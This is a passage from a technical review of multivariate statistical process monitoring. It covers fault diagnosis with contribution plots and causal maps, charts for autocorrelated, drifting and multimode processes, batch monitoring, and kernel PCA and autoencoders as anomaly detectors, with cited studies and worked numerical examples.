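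The main difficulty is the number of terms, which is *p* × 2^(*p* - 1) for *p* variables (Verron, Li and Tiplica, 2010, *Fault detection and isolation of faults in a multivariate process*). Three variables have six possible orders and 12 distinct terms, but 20 variables have more than ten million terms. Engineers can check the unconditional terms first, then those that condition on one other variable, and stop when they find a term that explains the alarm. Mason and colleagues later published a five-step procedure to shorten the search, but Verron and colleagues cite an objection that it still leaves too many terms.

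### How often the methods name the right variable

Alcala and Qin tested their method on six simulated sensors that responded to three hidden quantities. In each of 2,000 trials, they added a bias of random size to one randomly chosen sensor. SPE detected 78.4% of these faults and T-squared detected 25.7%. The table shows how often the faulty sensor had the largest contribution once a chart had detected the fault. Picking a sensor at random would be right about 17% of the time.

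| Contributions to | Plain, after SPE alarm | Reconstruction-based, after SPE alarm | Plain, after T-squared alarm | Reconstruction-based, after T-squared alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3% | 90.9% | 60.7% | 91.1% |
| T-squared | 46.8% | 57.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Combined index | 95.3% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

Reconstruction improved the results except where they were already perfect, but the choice of statistic mattered more. Contributions to T-squared identified the responsible variables poorly after SPE alarms, probably because many of those faults barely changed the scores. The combined index gave the best results with either kind of contribution. It measures deviations in every direction, so it can separate variables that SPE ranks equally, as full T-squared does for the lot at (3, 0).

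Van den Kerkhof and colleagues ran a similar simulation and added a comparison that Alcala and Qin had left out, ranking the sensors by how many standard deviations each reading was from its mean. Reconstruction-based contributions to SPE identified the biased sensor more often than this ranking did when the bias was small, and both methods were right every time when it was large. Models that kept two or four directions instead of the correct three did worse, so an error in choosing *A* affects diagnosis as well as detection.

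When two sensors had equal biases in the same direction, the simple rule was better overall than any of the contribution methods. Plain contributions to SPE identified the faulty pair at most 7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for picking two of the six sensors at random. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore recommend using the multivariate charts to detect a fault and single-variable deviations to locate it, unless engineers know what each principal direction means physically, in which case it is better to look at which scores are abnormal.

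Fuentes-García and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from a wider range of data. They simulated reference sets of 100 samples with 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, and altered one to three variables until one of the statistics reached twice its limit. They divided the average contribution of the altered variables by that of the others, so a method with a ratio of 1 could not diagnose the alarm. The square of each variable's own deviation gave the highest ratio in most cases, except for SPE with 100 variables, where plain and reconstruction-based contributions did better. Tests with a simulated yeast fermentation and with network traffic gave broadly similar results, although the differences between methods for SPE were often too small to matter in practice.

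These comparisons favour the simple rule somewhat, because both groups created faults by pushing readings away from values recorded in normal operation. The rule can fail when a sensor sticks at its mean while the process moves. If three thermometers read 3, 3 and 0 because the third has stuck, ranking by deviation puts the two working thermometers first, while the stuck one makes the largest contribution to SPE. The rule also can't single out a variable in a lot such as (2, 2), where both deviate equally. Engineers should look at both the raw deviations and the contributions, and treat a disagreement between them as a sign that more than one explanation fits.

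### From the variable to the cause

A method that always found the abnormal variable might still not find the cause. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues point out that principal component analysis models correlation, not causation. In the earlier example of a fouled reactor, the controller opens the cooling valve further to keep the temperature steady. The valve position may then have the largest contribution, but replacing the valve would not remove the fouling.

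The variable that contributes most to an alarm is not necessarily its cause, but Boonkhao, Mothayakul and colleagues (2024), in *Time-varying Multivariate Statistical Process Control for Solar Photovoltaic Monitoring*, define it as the root cause. At one moment in their data from a solar installation in Thailand, T-squared was 46.65 against a limit of 5.24, and the panels' voltage contributed most. They concluded that the voltage was the root cause and confirmed that it had been fluctuating. But the voltage is an output of the panels, and the current fluctuated as well. The seven monitored variables did not include the amount of sunlight, so either a passing cloud or a failing panel could explain the plot.

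Chiang and Braatz (2003), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, regard this as an inherent limitation of methods that use only data, and they add a map of which variables affect which. Li and colleagues combined such a map with the Mason-Tracy-Young decomposition. Verron and colleagues explain that each variable then needs only one term, conditional on its direct causes, so 20 variables need 20 terms instead of ten million.

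Suppose a feed rate drives a temperature, with a correlation of 0.94, and the feed rate rises by four standard deviations. The temperature then rises by the expected 3.76 standard deviations. Taking the feed rate first splits T-squared into a term of 16 for the feed rate and 0 for the temperature. Taking the temperature first gives 14.1 for the temperature and 1.9 for the feed rate, which would lead the engineer to investigate the temperature when the change began in the feed rate. The data fit both orders equally well, so the engineer can only choose between them by knowing how the process works.

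Paredes, Yang and Reis (2025), in *Decentralized causal-based monitoring for large-scale systems*, also blame smearing on the lack of a causal model. They compare each variable with a prediction from its direct causes, and tested this method on simulated networks of 50, 100 and 1,000 variables. They say they identified every faulty variable, but publish only detection results. They also assumed the causal network was known, which is a lot to assume for a plant with hundreds of sensors and many feedback loops.

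A causal map can lead only to the first measured variable that behaves abnormally. If that is the feed rate, someone must find out whether a valve stuck, a pump failed or an operator changed a setting. Yamanaka and colleagues therefore designed their wastewater monitor to list the eight variables with the largest contributions next to graphs of their recent history, so that operators can judge what has changed. A sludge collector at the plant once failed and nobody noticed for about 24 hours, while the sludge concentration fell and the water quality gradually got worse. A contribution plot could have directed an operator to the sludge concentration, but the operator would still have had to work out that the collector had failed.

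## Serial dependence, slow drift and several operating modes

The control limits described so far assume that samples are independent and that normal operation always has the same mean and covariance. Few plants meet either assumption. A large tank cannot change temperature much in a second, so readings one second apart are nearly identical. Catalysts lose activity and heat exchangers foul over months, and many plants switch between products, so the mean and covariance change too.

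### Samples that resemble their neighbours

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a variable with its own earlier values. A simple model of it is

*x*ₜ = φ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where *x*ₜ is the deviation from the mean at sample *t*, εₜ is a new random disturbance, and φ lies between -1 and 1. If φ is 0, the samples are independent. If φ is 0.9, a deviation takes about seven samples to shrink by half. A negative φ makes high and low readings alternate, as can happen when a controller overcorrects.

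Autocorrelated samples carry less information than independent ones. The average of *n* samples is only as precise as the average of about *n*(1 - φ)/(1 + φ) independent samples. With φ at 0.9, a reference set of 500 samples is equivalent to about 26 independent samples for estimating the mean and about 52 for the variance. Limits calculated for 500 independent samples are therefore too low. Sampling ten times as often over the same period does not help, because the 5,000 samples are still equivalent to about 26 independent ones for estimating the mean.

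Autocorrelation also makes false alarms cluster. Suppose a chart has limits at three standard deviations and a normal sample exceeds the upper limit. The next sample has a 0.27% chance of being outside the limits if the samples are independent, but about a 45% chance if φ is 0.9. The overall share of normal samples outside the limits is still 0.27% if the variance is correct, so the gaps between clusters are longer. An operator who sees several alarms in a row may mistake them for a real fault.

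The choice of covariance estimate matters much more when samples are autocorrelated. An earlier section described estimating the covariance from the differences between consecutive samples, which protects against a jump in the reference set. When φ is 0.9, consecutive samples differ so little that this estimate is a tenth of the true covariance. T-squared is then ten times too high, and with two variables about 63% of normal samples exceed the 1% limit of 9.21.

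### The effect on run lengths

Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components*, simulated the effect of ignoring autocorrelation. In their simplest case, two variables received random disturbances with a correlation of 0.9, and each variable had its own φ. They fitted a model to 500 normal samples using the ordinary covariance matrix, then counted the samples until the first alarm (the run length). They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The table shows the average run lengths for full T-squared. Each shift is one standard deviation.

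| φ of the two variables | Normal operation | One variable shifts | Both shift the same way | They shift in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 402 | 6.3 | 69.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 573 | 39.8 | 192.4 | 12.0 |
| 0.9 and -0.9 | 902 | 253.6 | 79.4 | 62.7 |

Autocorrelation delayed the first false alarm, mainly because the false alarms cluster. Each normal sample still has about the same chance of exceeding the limit, because the ordinary covariance matrix already includes the extra variance that autocorrelation causes. Vanhatalo and Kulahci describe the delay as a lower false alarm rate, but the average run length counts only the samples before the first alarm.

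Detection was slower in every case, partly because consecutive samples repeat much of the same information. If the first sample after a shift stays below the limit, the next probably will too.

A second cause of slow detection is that unequal autocorrelation weakens the correlation between variables. Suppose two thermometers measure the same stream, one bare and one inside a heavy metal sheath. The bare one responds at once, while the other responds gradually, so their readings often disagree even though both follow the same events. If the two values of φ are φ₁ and φ₂, the correlation between the variables is

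0.9 × √((1 - φ₁²)(1 - φ₂²)) / (1 - φ₁φ₂)

With autoregressive coefficients of 0.9 and 0, the correlation between the two measurements falls from 0.9 to 0.39. With coefficients of 0.9 and -0.9, it falls to 0.09, and there is almost no longer a narrow direction, one in which the measurements normally vary little, where a broken relationship would be easy to detect. If the two measurements shift by one standard deviation in opposite directions, the mean moves 4.5 standard deviations along that direction when the correlation is 0.9, but only 1.5 when it is 0.09.

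The same effect can shrink or eliminate the residual subspace. In a simulation with five variables, Vanhatalo and Kulahci kept enough directions to explain 90.1% of the variance. Two or three were usually enough when the samples were independent. With strong autocorrelation of opposite signs, almost every model needed all five, so SPE could not be calculated. In another setting the model kept four directions, and SPE was slow to detect shifts that broke the normal correlations, because those shifts barely moved the process along the fifth, the only direction left for SPE. Autocorrelation had much less effect on the detection of larger shifts.

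### Dynamic principal component analysis

Ku, Storer and Georgakis proposed dynamic principal component analysis in *Disturbance Detection and Isolation by Dynamic Principal Component Analysis* (1995). Engineers append earlier readings to each sample, so that each row contains the current values of all variables, their values one sample ago, and perhaps those from two samples ago. They then fit an ordinary principal component model to the longer rows and calculate T-squared and SPE as before. The model now includes the normal relationships between current and earlier readings.

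If a variable has a φ of 0.9 and each row contains its current and previous values, those two values have a correlation of 0.9, so the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. When the variable jumps from -1.5 to 1.5 standard deviations in one step, both readings are well within their usual range. But SPE is 4.5, above its 1% limit of 0.66, because the variable normally does not move that far in one step.

The lagged values can also reveal the failed data link from an earlier section, which keeps repeating one set of good readings. Suppose the readings include a tank's level and the flows in and out. The level should rise whenever more liquid enters than leaves. If the repeated readings show a higher flow in than out, the level stays constant when it should be rising, and SPE can detect the contradiction. Even with lagged values, a model of just one variable would miss a frozen reading, because a change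 of zero is normal.

Ku and colleagues choose the number of lags by adding one at a time until another lag reveals no new relationship between the variables. Each lag adds a column for every sensor, so 50 sensors with two lags need 150 columns and a larger reference set. A single bad reading also appears in several rows and can cause several alarms. Vanhatalo and Kulahci argue that the extra columns make the model harder to interpret and the cause of a fault harder to find.

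Dynamic models do not remove all the autocorrelation. In the one-variable example, the SPE chart depends on the difference between consecutive readings, which is almost uncorrelated over time, so false alarms on that chart hardly cluster. The T-squared chart depends on their sum, which remains strongly autocorrelated. Vanhatalo and Kulahci point to a 2013 method by Rato and Reis that removes the remaining correlation from the residuals. The benchmark section compares detection rates for dynamic and ordinary models.

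Another approach is to fit a time-series model, predict each sample from earlier ones, and monitor the prediction errors. If the model is correct, the errors are independent and the usual limits apply. But the predictions soon adjust to a lasting fault. If a variable with a φ of 0.9 shifts by three standard deviations, the first prediction error after the shift is off by 6.9 of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The next prediction already includes 90% of the shift, so later errors are off by only 0.69 standard deviations. A smaller shift that causes no alarm at first may therefore take a long time to detect.

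### Charts that accumulate evidence

A small lasting fault may never make any one sample look unusual, but it moves the average of many samples. The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average, which Lowry and colleagues introduced in 1992, keeps a running average of the deviations and gives recent ones more weight:

*w*ₜ = *rz*ₜ + (1 - *r*)*w*ₜ₋₁

Here *z*ₜ is the list of deviations from the mean at sample *t*, *w*ₜ is the running average, and *r* is the weight of the newest sample. For independent samples, *w* eventually has *r*/(2 - *r*) times the covariance of a single sample, so the monitored statistic is

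T²ₜ = ((2 - *r*)/*r*) *w*ₜᵀ*S*⁻¹*w*ₜ

When *r* is 1, this is the ordinary T-squared. Setting *r* to 0.1 gives the average about one nineteenth of the variance of a single sample, which makes small shifts easier to detect. The table compares the two charts for two variables, with each chart's limit set to give an average run length of 200 under normal operation. Shift size is measured as Mahalanobis distance.

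| Shift | Ordinary T-squared (limit 10.6) | Running average with *r* = 0.1 (limit 8.64) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 116 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 42 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The running average detects small shifts about four times as fast, but it takes a few samples to move, so it detects large shifts slightly more slowly. Engineers can run both charts together, with higher limits to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

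The multivariate cumulative sum is an alternative that adds up deviations instead of averaging them. In the version that Crosier published in 1988, engineers add the new deviations to a running total *s* and measure the Mahalanobis length of the result:

*C*ₜ = length of (*s*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ)

If *C*ₜ is no greater than an allowance *k*, the total returns to zero. Otherwise, it becomes

*s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ)(1 - *k*/*C*ₜ)

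which shortens it by *k*. The chart raises an alarm when the length of *s* exceeds a limit. Engineers often set *k* to half the size of the shift they want to detect. Normal deviations point in varying directions and mostly cancel out, while a lasting shift adds to the total faster than the allowance reduces it.

Engineers can accumulate evidence in the residual subspace by averaging the residuals before squaring them. Averaging the SPE values is less effective because squaring removes the signs, so the noise can no longer cancel.

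Autocorrelation causes more false alarms on accumulating charts than on an ordinary T-squared chart, because neighbouring deviations cancel out less than independent ones do. With *r* at 0.1 and both variables at a φ of 0.9, the variance of the running average is 9.5 times what the formula assumes. About 64% of normal samples would then exceed the limit of 8.64, instead of about 1.3%. Engineers must allow for the autocorrelation before using an accumulating chart, for instance by setting its limit from long stretches of normal data.

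*Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* studies a small, lasting fault in a diesel engine. It examines the relationship between the air/fuel ratio and five engine variables while the engine cleans its exhaust catalyst. Each observation is a set of two-second curves. During the fault, the air/fuel ratio falls too low, which makes the catalyst less effective and raises emissions. The paper tests two monitors on 20 faulty observations, with limits set for an average run length of 100 under normal operation.

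The first monitor predicts the air/fuel ratio from the engine variables and calculates T-squared and SPE from each observation's prediction errors separately. Its T-squared rose slightly during the fault but exceeded its limit at only one observation, and its SPE never exceeded its limit. An operator could easily have dismissed that one alarm, because a chart with this run length has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent observations. The second monitor keeps re-estimating the relationship between these variables and gives each observation 0.95 times the weight of the next. Its T-squared raised an alarm at the tenth faulty observation and kept rising to the end.

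This is only one sequence, and the researchers made the normal observations by replacing the faulty part of real recordings with values from a model. The two monitors also track different quantities, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Simulations in the same paper support the general result, with the largest advantage for small and medium changes. But the method assumes independent observations, and the researchers leave autocorrelated data to future work.

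### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Many engineers act only after, say, three alarms in a row. If each normal sample has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit and the samples are independent, the chance that three consecutive samples all exceed it is one in a million. With a sample every minute, a false run of three would occur about once every two years.

Autocorrelation makes these runs much more common. Suppose T-squared uses one score with a φ of 0.9. After one false alarm, the next sample also exceeds the limit about 51% of the time. The chance that three consecutive samples all exceed it is about 0.3%, roughly 3,000 times the chance for independent samples. With a sample every minute, about four samples a day would complete a false run of three.

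The rule also delays detection. If a fault puts half of all samples above the limit and the samples are independent, the first alarm takes two samples on average, but the first run of three alarms takes 14. If the fault puts only 10% of samples above the limit, the averages are 10 and 1,110. The rule therefore suits large faults that keep the statistic above its limit. It would have missed the engine fault with the first monitor, whose only alarm was isolated.

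Engineers can check the rule by counting runs of alarms in normal data not used to fit the model. They can also apply it to samples further apart. With φ at 0.9, samples 20 apart have a correlation of only 0.12, but a run of three then takes at least 40 sampling intervals.

### Models that follow a drifting process

Some changes are permanent but harmless. As a catalyst ages, for example, operators may slowly raise the reactor temperature to keep production steady. A fixed model will eventually treat every normal sample as faulty. Recursive principal component analysis updates the mean and covariance with each new sample:

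*m*ₜ = (1 - η)*m*ₜ₋₁ + η*x*ₜ

*S*ₜ = (1 - η)*S*ₜ₋₁ + η(*x*ₜ - *m*ₜ)(*x*ₜ - *m*ₜ)ᵀ

where η is the weight of the new sample. Engineers then recalculate the eigenvectors and limits. A moving-window model does much the same by fitting only the latest samples, perhaps the last 200, and dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

The model also adapts to slow faults, which can hide them. Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per sample and η is 0.01. The estimated mean follows the drift and settles one standard deviation behind it. After 1,000 samples the sensor is wrong by 10 standard deviations, but its measured deviation from the estimated mean is still only about one. With a fixed model, the drift alone would pass a limit of 2.58 standard deviations after 258 samples.

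A common precaution is to update the model only with samples that raise no alarm. This keeps out sudden faults, but samples from a slow fault may raise no alarm and still enter the model. Delaying the update is more effective. A window of 200 samples ending at the latest sample lags the drifting sensor by about one standard deviation, while a window ending 500 samples earlier lags it by about six. But the delay also makes the monitor more sensitive to harmless drift at the same speed.

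The data alone may not show whether a slow change is harmless. An ageing catalyst and a fouled heat exchanger can both make a temperature rise by the same amount each week. Engineers can run the original model alongside the adaptive one and ask someone to explain the difference between them once it reaches a set size. They can also set fixed bounds on how far the adaptive mean may move.

### Several operating modes

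A plant that makes several products may switch within minutes between stable conditions, called operating modes. A separate model for each mode can detect faults that a single model would miss, as in Liu and Liu's cooling system, but using these models requires knowing the current mode.

If the production schedule records the mode, engineers can use it to select the model. Otherwise, they can compare each sample with every model and raise an alarm only if none fits. This can miss a plant running in the wrong mode. Suppose grade A needs 180 °C and grade B needs 200 °C. If the reactor runs at 200 °C during an order for grade A, the sample fits the model for grade B and raises no alarm. Samples taken during a changeover between modes may fit neither model, so engineers have to model the changeover separately or suspend the alarms until it ends.

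Recursive models handle sudden switches between operating modes poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, consider them suitable only when conditions change slowly. After a switch, a recursive model gives false alarms until it adapts, and by then it has lost much of what it learned about the old mode. Machine learning researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting when it happens to a neural network learning a new task.

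Zhang and colleagues adapted a remedy from neural networks called elastic weight consolidation. They fit a model to the first mode and discard its data, keeping only the principal directions and a matrix of how much each part of them matters. For the next mode, they choose the directions *P* that minimise

total SPE of the new samples + trace[(*P* - *P*₁)ᵀΩ(*P* - *P*₁)]

where *P*₁ holds the old directions, Ω is the matrix of importance, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the old directions. If Ω is zero, the result is an ordinary principal component model of the new mode. If Ω is very large, the old directions hardly change.

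They tested the method on eight simulated variables that depended on three hidden quantities. The process ran in one mode, switched to a second, and then either returned to the first or entered a similar mode that was not in the training data. The table shows false alarm rates from the period before one sensor became biased, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The intended rate on each chart was 1%.

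| Method | The first mode returns | A similar new mode begins |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Mixture of principal component models | 1.8% | 51% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 23% | 75% |
| Recursive principal component analysis | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary model of the second mode alone gave false alarms on 44% of samples when the first mode returned. All the methods detected at least 97% of the faulty samples, but the recursive model did so by treating every sample as faulty.

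The results are less impressive than they look, because Zhang and colleagues used normal data from each new mode to recalculate the means and standard deviations for their own method. The method therefore had to retain only the directions. This step also requires engineers to know that the plant has switched modes and is running normally. Zhang and colleagues do not describe doing the same for the recursive and mixture models, which may account for some of the difference. The mixture of principal component models also had a lower false alarm rate when the old mode returned, although it needed data from both modes together.

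The false alarm rate for elastic weight consolidation also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the modes are similar and that it retains information about recent modes better than about early ones. It is most useful when old data are unavailable or too large to keep. Otherwise, a separate model for each mode is simpler and avoids a compromise between modes.

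Operating conditions may also vary continuously, as the load on a motor does. Suppose the motor's vibration has a standard deviation of 1 unit at low load and 3 units at full load, and the motor spends half its time at each. A single limit of 6.98 units either side of the mean gives an overall false alarm rate of 1%. But the rate is 2% at full load and almost zero at low load, where a deviation of six standard deviations would go undetected. Limits of 2.58 units at low load and 7.73 units at full load give a rate of 1% in both conditions.

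If the mean also changes with the load, engineers can predict it from the load and monitor the difference between the measurements and the predicted mean. The first monitor in the engine example, which Centofanti and colleagues published in 2021, uses this approach to account for changes in engine speed, fuel injection and other conditions. This monitor cannot detect an abnormal condition if the response is normal for that condition, so engineers need to monitor the conditions too.

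### Batch processes

In a batch process, normal operation changes from minute to minute according to a plan. A reactor might start at 60 °C and reach 90 °C after an hour. A temperature of 75 °C would be normal halfway through but abnormal after five minutes, and a model that ignored time would classify it as normal at both times.

Nomikos and MacGregor therefore compare each moment of a batch with the same moment in past good batches. They subtract each variable's average path, so a planned rise in temperature no longer counts as variation. The principal directions describe how deviations at different times are related, for example when slow heating in the first stage is followed by a late reaction in the second. A later section describes a similar comparison for agents at equal time steps of an episode.

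Nomikos and MacGregor offer three ways to fill in a batch's future measurements, because their model needs measurements from the whole batch but operators want an alarm while the batch is still running. The first assumes that the rest of the batch will follow the average path. This makes it cautious, because an early deviation has little effect on the scores. The second assumes that the current deviations will continue. The third estimates the scores from the measurements so far and uses the model to predict the rest, but these scores can be unreliable near the start, when there are few measurements.

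Batches can also take different lengths of time, so the same minute may fall in different stages of different batches. Engineers can match batches by a measure of progress, such as the share of raw material that has reacted. This hides the delay when a batch goes through every stage correctly but too slowly, so they should monitor elapsed time as an extra variable.

### Matching the remedy to the change

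In their 2015 review of principal component monitoring for time-dependent data, De Ketelaere, Hubert and Schmitt distinguish autocorrelation from changes in the process itself. A process is stationary if its mean, covariance and autocorrelation stay the same over time. Dynamic models suit stationary processes with autocorrelation, while recursive and moving-window models suit nonstationary processes. The table also covers the other kinds of change.

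| Normal behaviour | Suitable remedy | What the remedy can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation around a fixed mean | Lagged values or prediction errors | With prediction errors, a small lasting shift |
| Slow, harmless drift | A recursive or moving-window model | A slow fault |
| Switches between known modes | A separate model for each mode | Operation in the wrong mode |
| Continuous changes in load | Predictions and limits that depend on the load | An abnormal load |
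| A planned path over time | Comparison with the same stage of good batches | A batch that progresses too slowly |

The table omits accumulating charts because they address the size of the fault rather than the behaviour of the normal process. Engineers can combine them with most of these remedies, but combining them with an adaptive model needs care. If the model adapts to a small lasting shift within 50 samples, the chart has only those samples to detect it.

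A short record may not show whether a process is drifting or only strongly autocorrelated. If φ is 0.999, a deviation takes about 700 samples to shrink by half, so 500 samples could look like a steady drift even if the variable would later return to its mean. To distinguish the two, engineers can fit a fixed model to early data and test it on normal samples from later weeks. If the false alarm rate keeps rising as the model ages, the process is probably drifting. If the rate rises and falls, the reference set was probably too short to include all the normal variation, and a longer one may remove the need for an adaptive model.

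## Nonlinear models and neural network features

The models so far all describe normal data with a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat subspace. An earlier section showed that a curved relationship between flow and pressure drop can cause a false alarm when the flow rises far above its usual range. A curved relationship can also make an abnormal sample look normal.

### Normal data on a curve

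Suppose normal samples of two variables in the same units are spread evenly along the upper half of a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Their mean is (0, 0.64), in the empty space below the arc. The variance is 0.5 horizontally and 0.095 vertically, and the correlation is zero. If engineers keep only the horizontal direction, the principal subspace is a horizontal line through the mean.

An abnormal sample at (0, 0.2) is 0.8 units from the nearest normal sample, but its T-squared is 0 and its SPE is only 0.19. Normal samples at the two ends of the arc have an SPE of 0.41, so a limit that 1% of normal samples exceed would be about 0.39, and neither chart flags the abnormal sample. Keeping both directions does not help, because it leaves no residual and the sample's full T-squared is 2.0, the average for normal samples.

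A curve that bends through many dimensions can also leave few of them for the residual subspace. For example, a spot of light that moves along a row of 100 pixels and lights each pixel in turn varies only in position, but the covariance matrix of the pixels has 99 equal nonzero eigenvalues. A rule that requires 85% of the variance would keep 85 directions and leave only 15 for SPE.

If engineers know the shape of the curve, they can add variables that make the relationship linear. On the arc, the squares of the two variables add up to 1, which is a linear relationship once the squares are included as third and fourth variables. A model that keeps three directions then has one residual direction, along which normal samples do not vary, so their SPE is 0. The sample at (0, 0.2) has an SPE of 0.46. Adding the square of the flow would also prevent the false alarm on the pipe.

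### Kernel principal component analysis

Engineers usually don't know the shape of the curve. Kernel principal component analysis adds a very large number of nonlinear variables and fits a flat subspace in the enlarged space. It never calculates the new variables, because the method needs only the product of each pair of samples in that space, and a function called a kernel gives this product from the original readings. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

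k(*x*, *y*) = exp(-‖*x* - *y*‖²/(2σ²))

where ‖*x* - *y*‖ is the distance between the samples and σ is the kernel width. The kernel is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so it measures similarity.

Engineers calculate the kernel for every pair of the *n* reference samples. They centre the resulting *n* × *n* matrix, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean in the enlarged space, and find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For a new sample, they calculate its kernel with each reference sample and centre these values in the same way. *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026) gives the score along direction *h* as

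*t*ₕ = (*u*₁ₕk_c(*x*₁, *x*) + ... + *u*ₙₕk_c(*x*ₙ, *x*))/√λₕ

where k_c is the centred kernel, *u*ᵢₕ is the entry for reference sample *i* in eigenvector *h*, and λₕ is the eigenvalue. With *r* directions kept, the two statistics are

T² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + ... + *t*ᵣ²/λᵣ

SPE = k_c(*x*, *x*) - (*t*₁² + ... + *t*ᵣ²)

The first term of SPE is the sample's squared distance from the mean in the enlarged space. Subtracting the squared scores leaves the squared length of the residual. The eigenvalues here are sums over the reference set rather than variances, so T-squared is smaller than in the linear model by a factor of about *n*, and its limit must be on the same scale.

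*SPECTRA* (2026), a system for monitoring structures under changing operating conditions, uses both statistics with a Gaussian kernel. It treats T-squared as a measure of variation within the curved surface on which normal data lie, and SPE as a measure of novelty outside it. This interpretation is standard for linear models but less reliable with a Gaussian kernel. When a sample is far from all the normal ones, its kernel value with each of them is close to zero. As the sample moves farther away, T-squared approaches a fixed value, which may be below its control limit, and SPE approaches 1 or slightly more, which is high for a model that fits normal data closely. A large increase in throughput, which would raise T-squared in a linear model, may therefore raise only SPE in a kernel model.

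### The kernel width

The kernel width sets how close a new sample must be to the reference samples to count as normal. In the arc example, with a width of 0.2, the abnormal sample at (0, 0.2) has a kernel value below 0.0004 with every normal sample, so SPE detects it easily. With a width of 2, its kernel value with every normal sample is between 0.87 and 0.93, while the two ends of the arc have a kernel value of 0.61 with each other. At large widths, a kernel model that keeps only a few directions gives nearly the same results as the linear model, so it would treat the abnormal sample as normal.

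If the width is too small, each reference sample resembles only itself. New normal samples then fall in the gaps between reference samples and raise false alarms. Engineers can detect this problem with held-out normal data. Too large a width is harder to detect, because the model may have the intended false alarm rate and still miss faults.

Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, therefore used examples of faults to tune the kernel. They studied four faults in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which has 52 variables. Fault 1 is a sudden change in the ratio of two feeds, and fault 2 is a change in the composition of a feed. Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of another feed, suddenly in fault 3 and randomly in fault 9, and no sensor measures that temperature.

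Each chart's score is 1 minus the average of two proportions, the share of normal samples below the limit and the share of faulty samples above it. A perfect chart scores 0, and a chart that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. For fault 3, the linear model scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of directions kept. A model using a Gaussian kernel with a single width for all variables did no better, although both models detected fault 1.

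Duma and colleagues then gave each of the 52 variables its own kernel, with its own width, and added the kernels together. They adjusted the widths by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, until the model separated normal samples from faulty ones. This took at most four minutes on a laptop, and the resulting T-squared chart detected fault 3.

This result depends on having fault data for tuning, which Duma and colleagues acknowledge is a major drawback because ordinary process monitoring needs only normal data. To test whether the tuning works for other faults, they tuned a model on faults 1 and 3 and applied it to faults 2 and 9. It detected fault 2 clearly and fault 9 less well. But fault 9 affects the same temperature as fault 3, so it is a weak test of how the model would handle an unfamiliar fault. They show the results in charts and don't give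 detection rates.

Another reason for caution is that their list of the 52 variables begins with elapsed time, although they describe the variables as process measurements and controller outputs. This may be a labelling error. If time was an input, the chart could have separated the early normal samples from the later faulty ones by time alone.

*Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control* addresses another problem with tuning, that several settings may fit the data about equally well. It calculates the statistics for many plausible settings instead of choosing one, so each sample has a range of T-squared values. An engineer can then see whether an alarm depends on a particular choice of kernel.

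### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it. Its encoder turns the input into a short list of numbers called the code, and its decoder reconstructs the input from the code. The squared difference between the input and its reconstruction replaces SPE. The distance of the code from the average code, scaled by the covariance of the codes, replaces retained T-squared. If the network has only linear layers and is fully trained, its codes span the same subspace that principal component analysis finds.

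A nonlinear autoencoder can follow a curve. For the arc, the code could be a single number for the position along it, and the decoder would turn every code into a point on the arc. The autoencoder would then reconstruct the sample at (0, 0.2) as (0, 1), with a squared error of 0.64. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder that was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and then given a picture of a shoe among digits. The shoe has a reconstruction error of 0.062, and the next highest error is 0.022.

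The method works only if the autoencoder reconstructs abnormal inputs badly, but training rewards it only for reconstructing normal inputs well. In the arc example, an autoencoder with two numbers in its code could copy both coordinates of every sample, and the error would be zero whether or not the sample was normal. A shorter code prevents this copying, but the autoencoder may still reconstruct some abnormal inputs well.

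*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) begins with the linear case, where any sample in the principal subspace has zero error, however far it is from the data. It then explains why many nonlinear networks behave similarly. Most modern networks use rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Beyond the edge of the training data, moving further out may not switch any more units on or off, and the network then acts as a linear function. An autoencoder for the arc might therefore continue in a straight line from the end at (1, 0) and reconstruct a sample at (1, -3) almost perfectly.

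In small autoencoders trained on two-dimensional data, including points along a noisy parabola, the reconstruction error in some places well outside the data was lower than for much of the normal data. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, behaved better far from the data. But when the normal data formed two clusters, these networks also had low errors in a band between them.

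Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the possible codes for one that decoded to an image with a very low reconstruction error, and found an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

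These images came from a deliberate search, so they are evidence that bad failures exist, but not that such failures are common among naturally occurring anomalies. Bouman and Heskes also found that the failures depended on which digits were chosen and on the network's random starting values, and that they could appear and disappear during training. They recommend searching for such inputs before relying on an autoencoder. Failing to find any does not prove that none exist, especially when the code has many dimensions.

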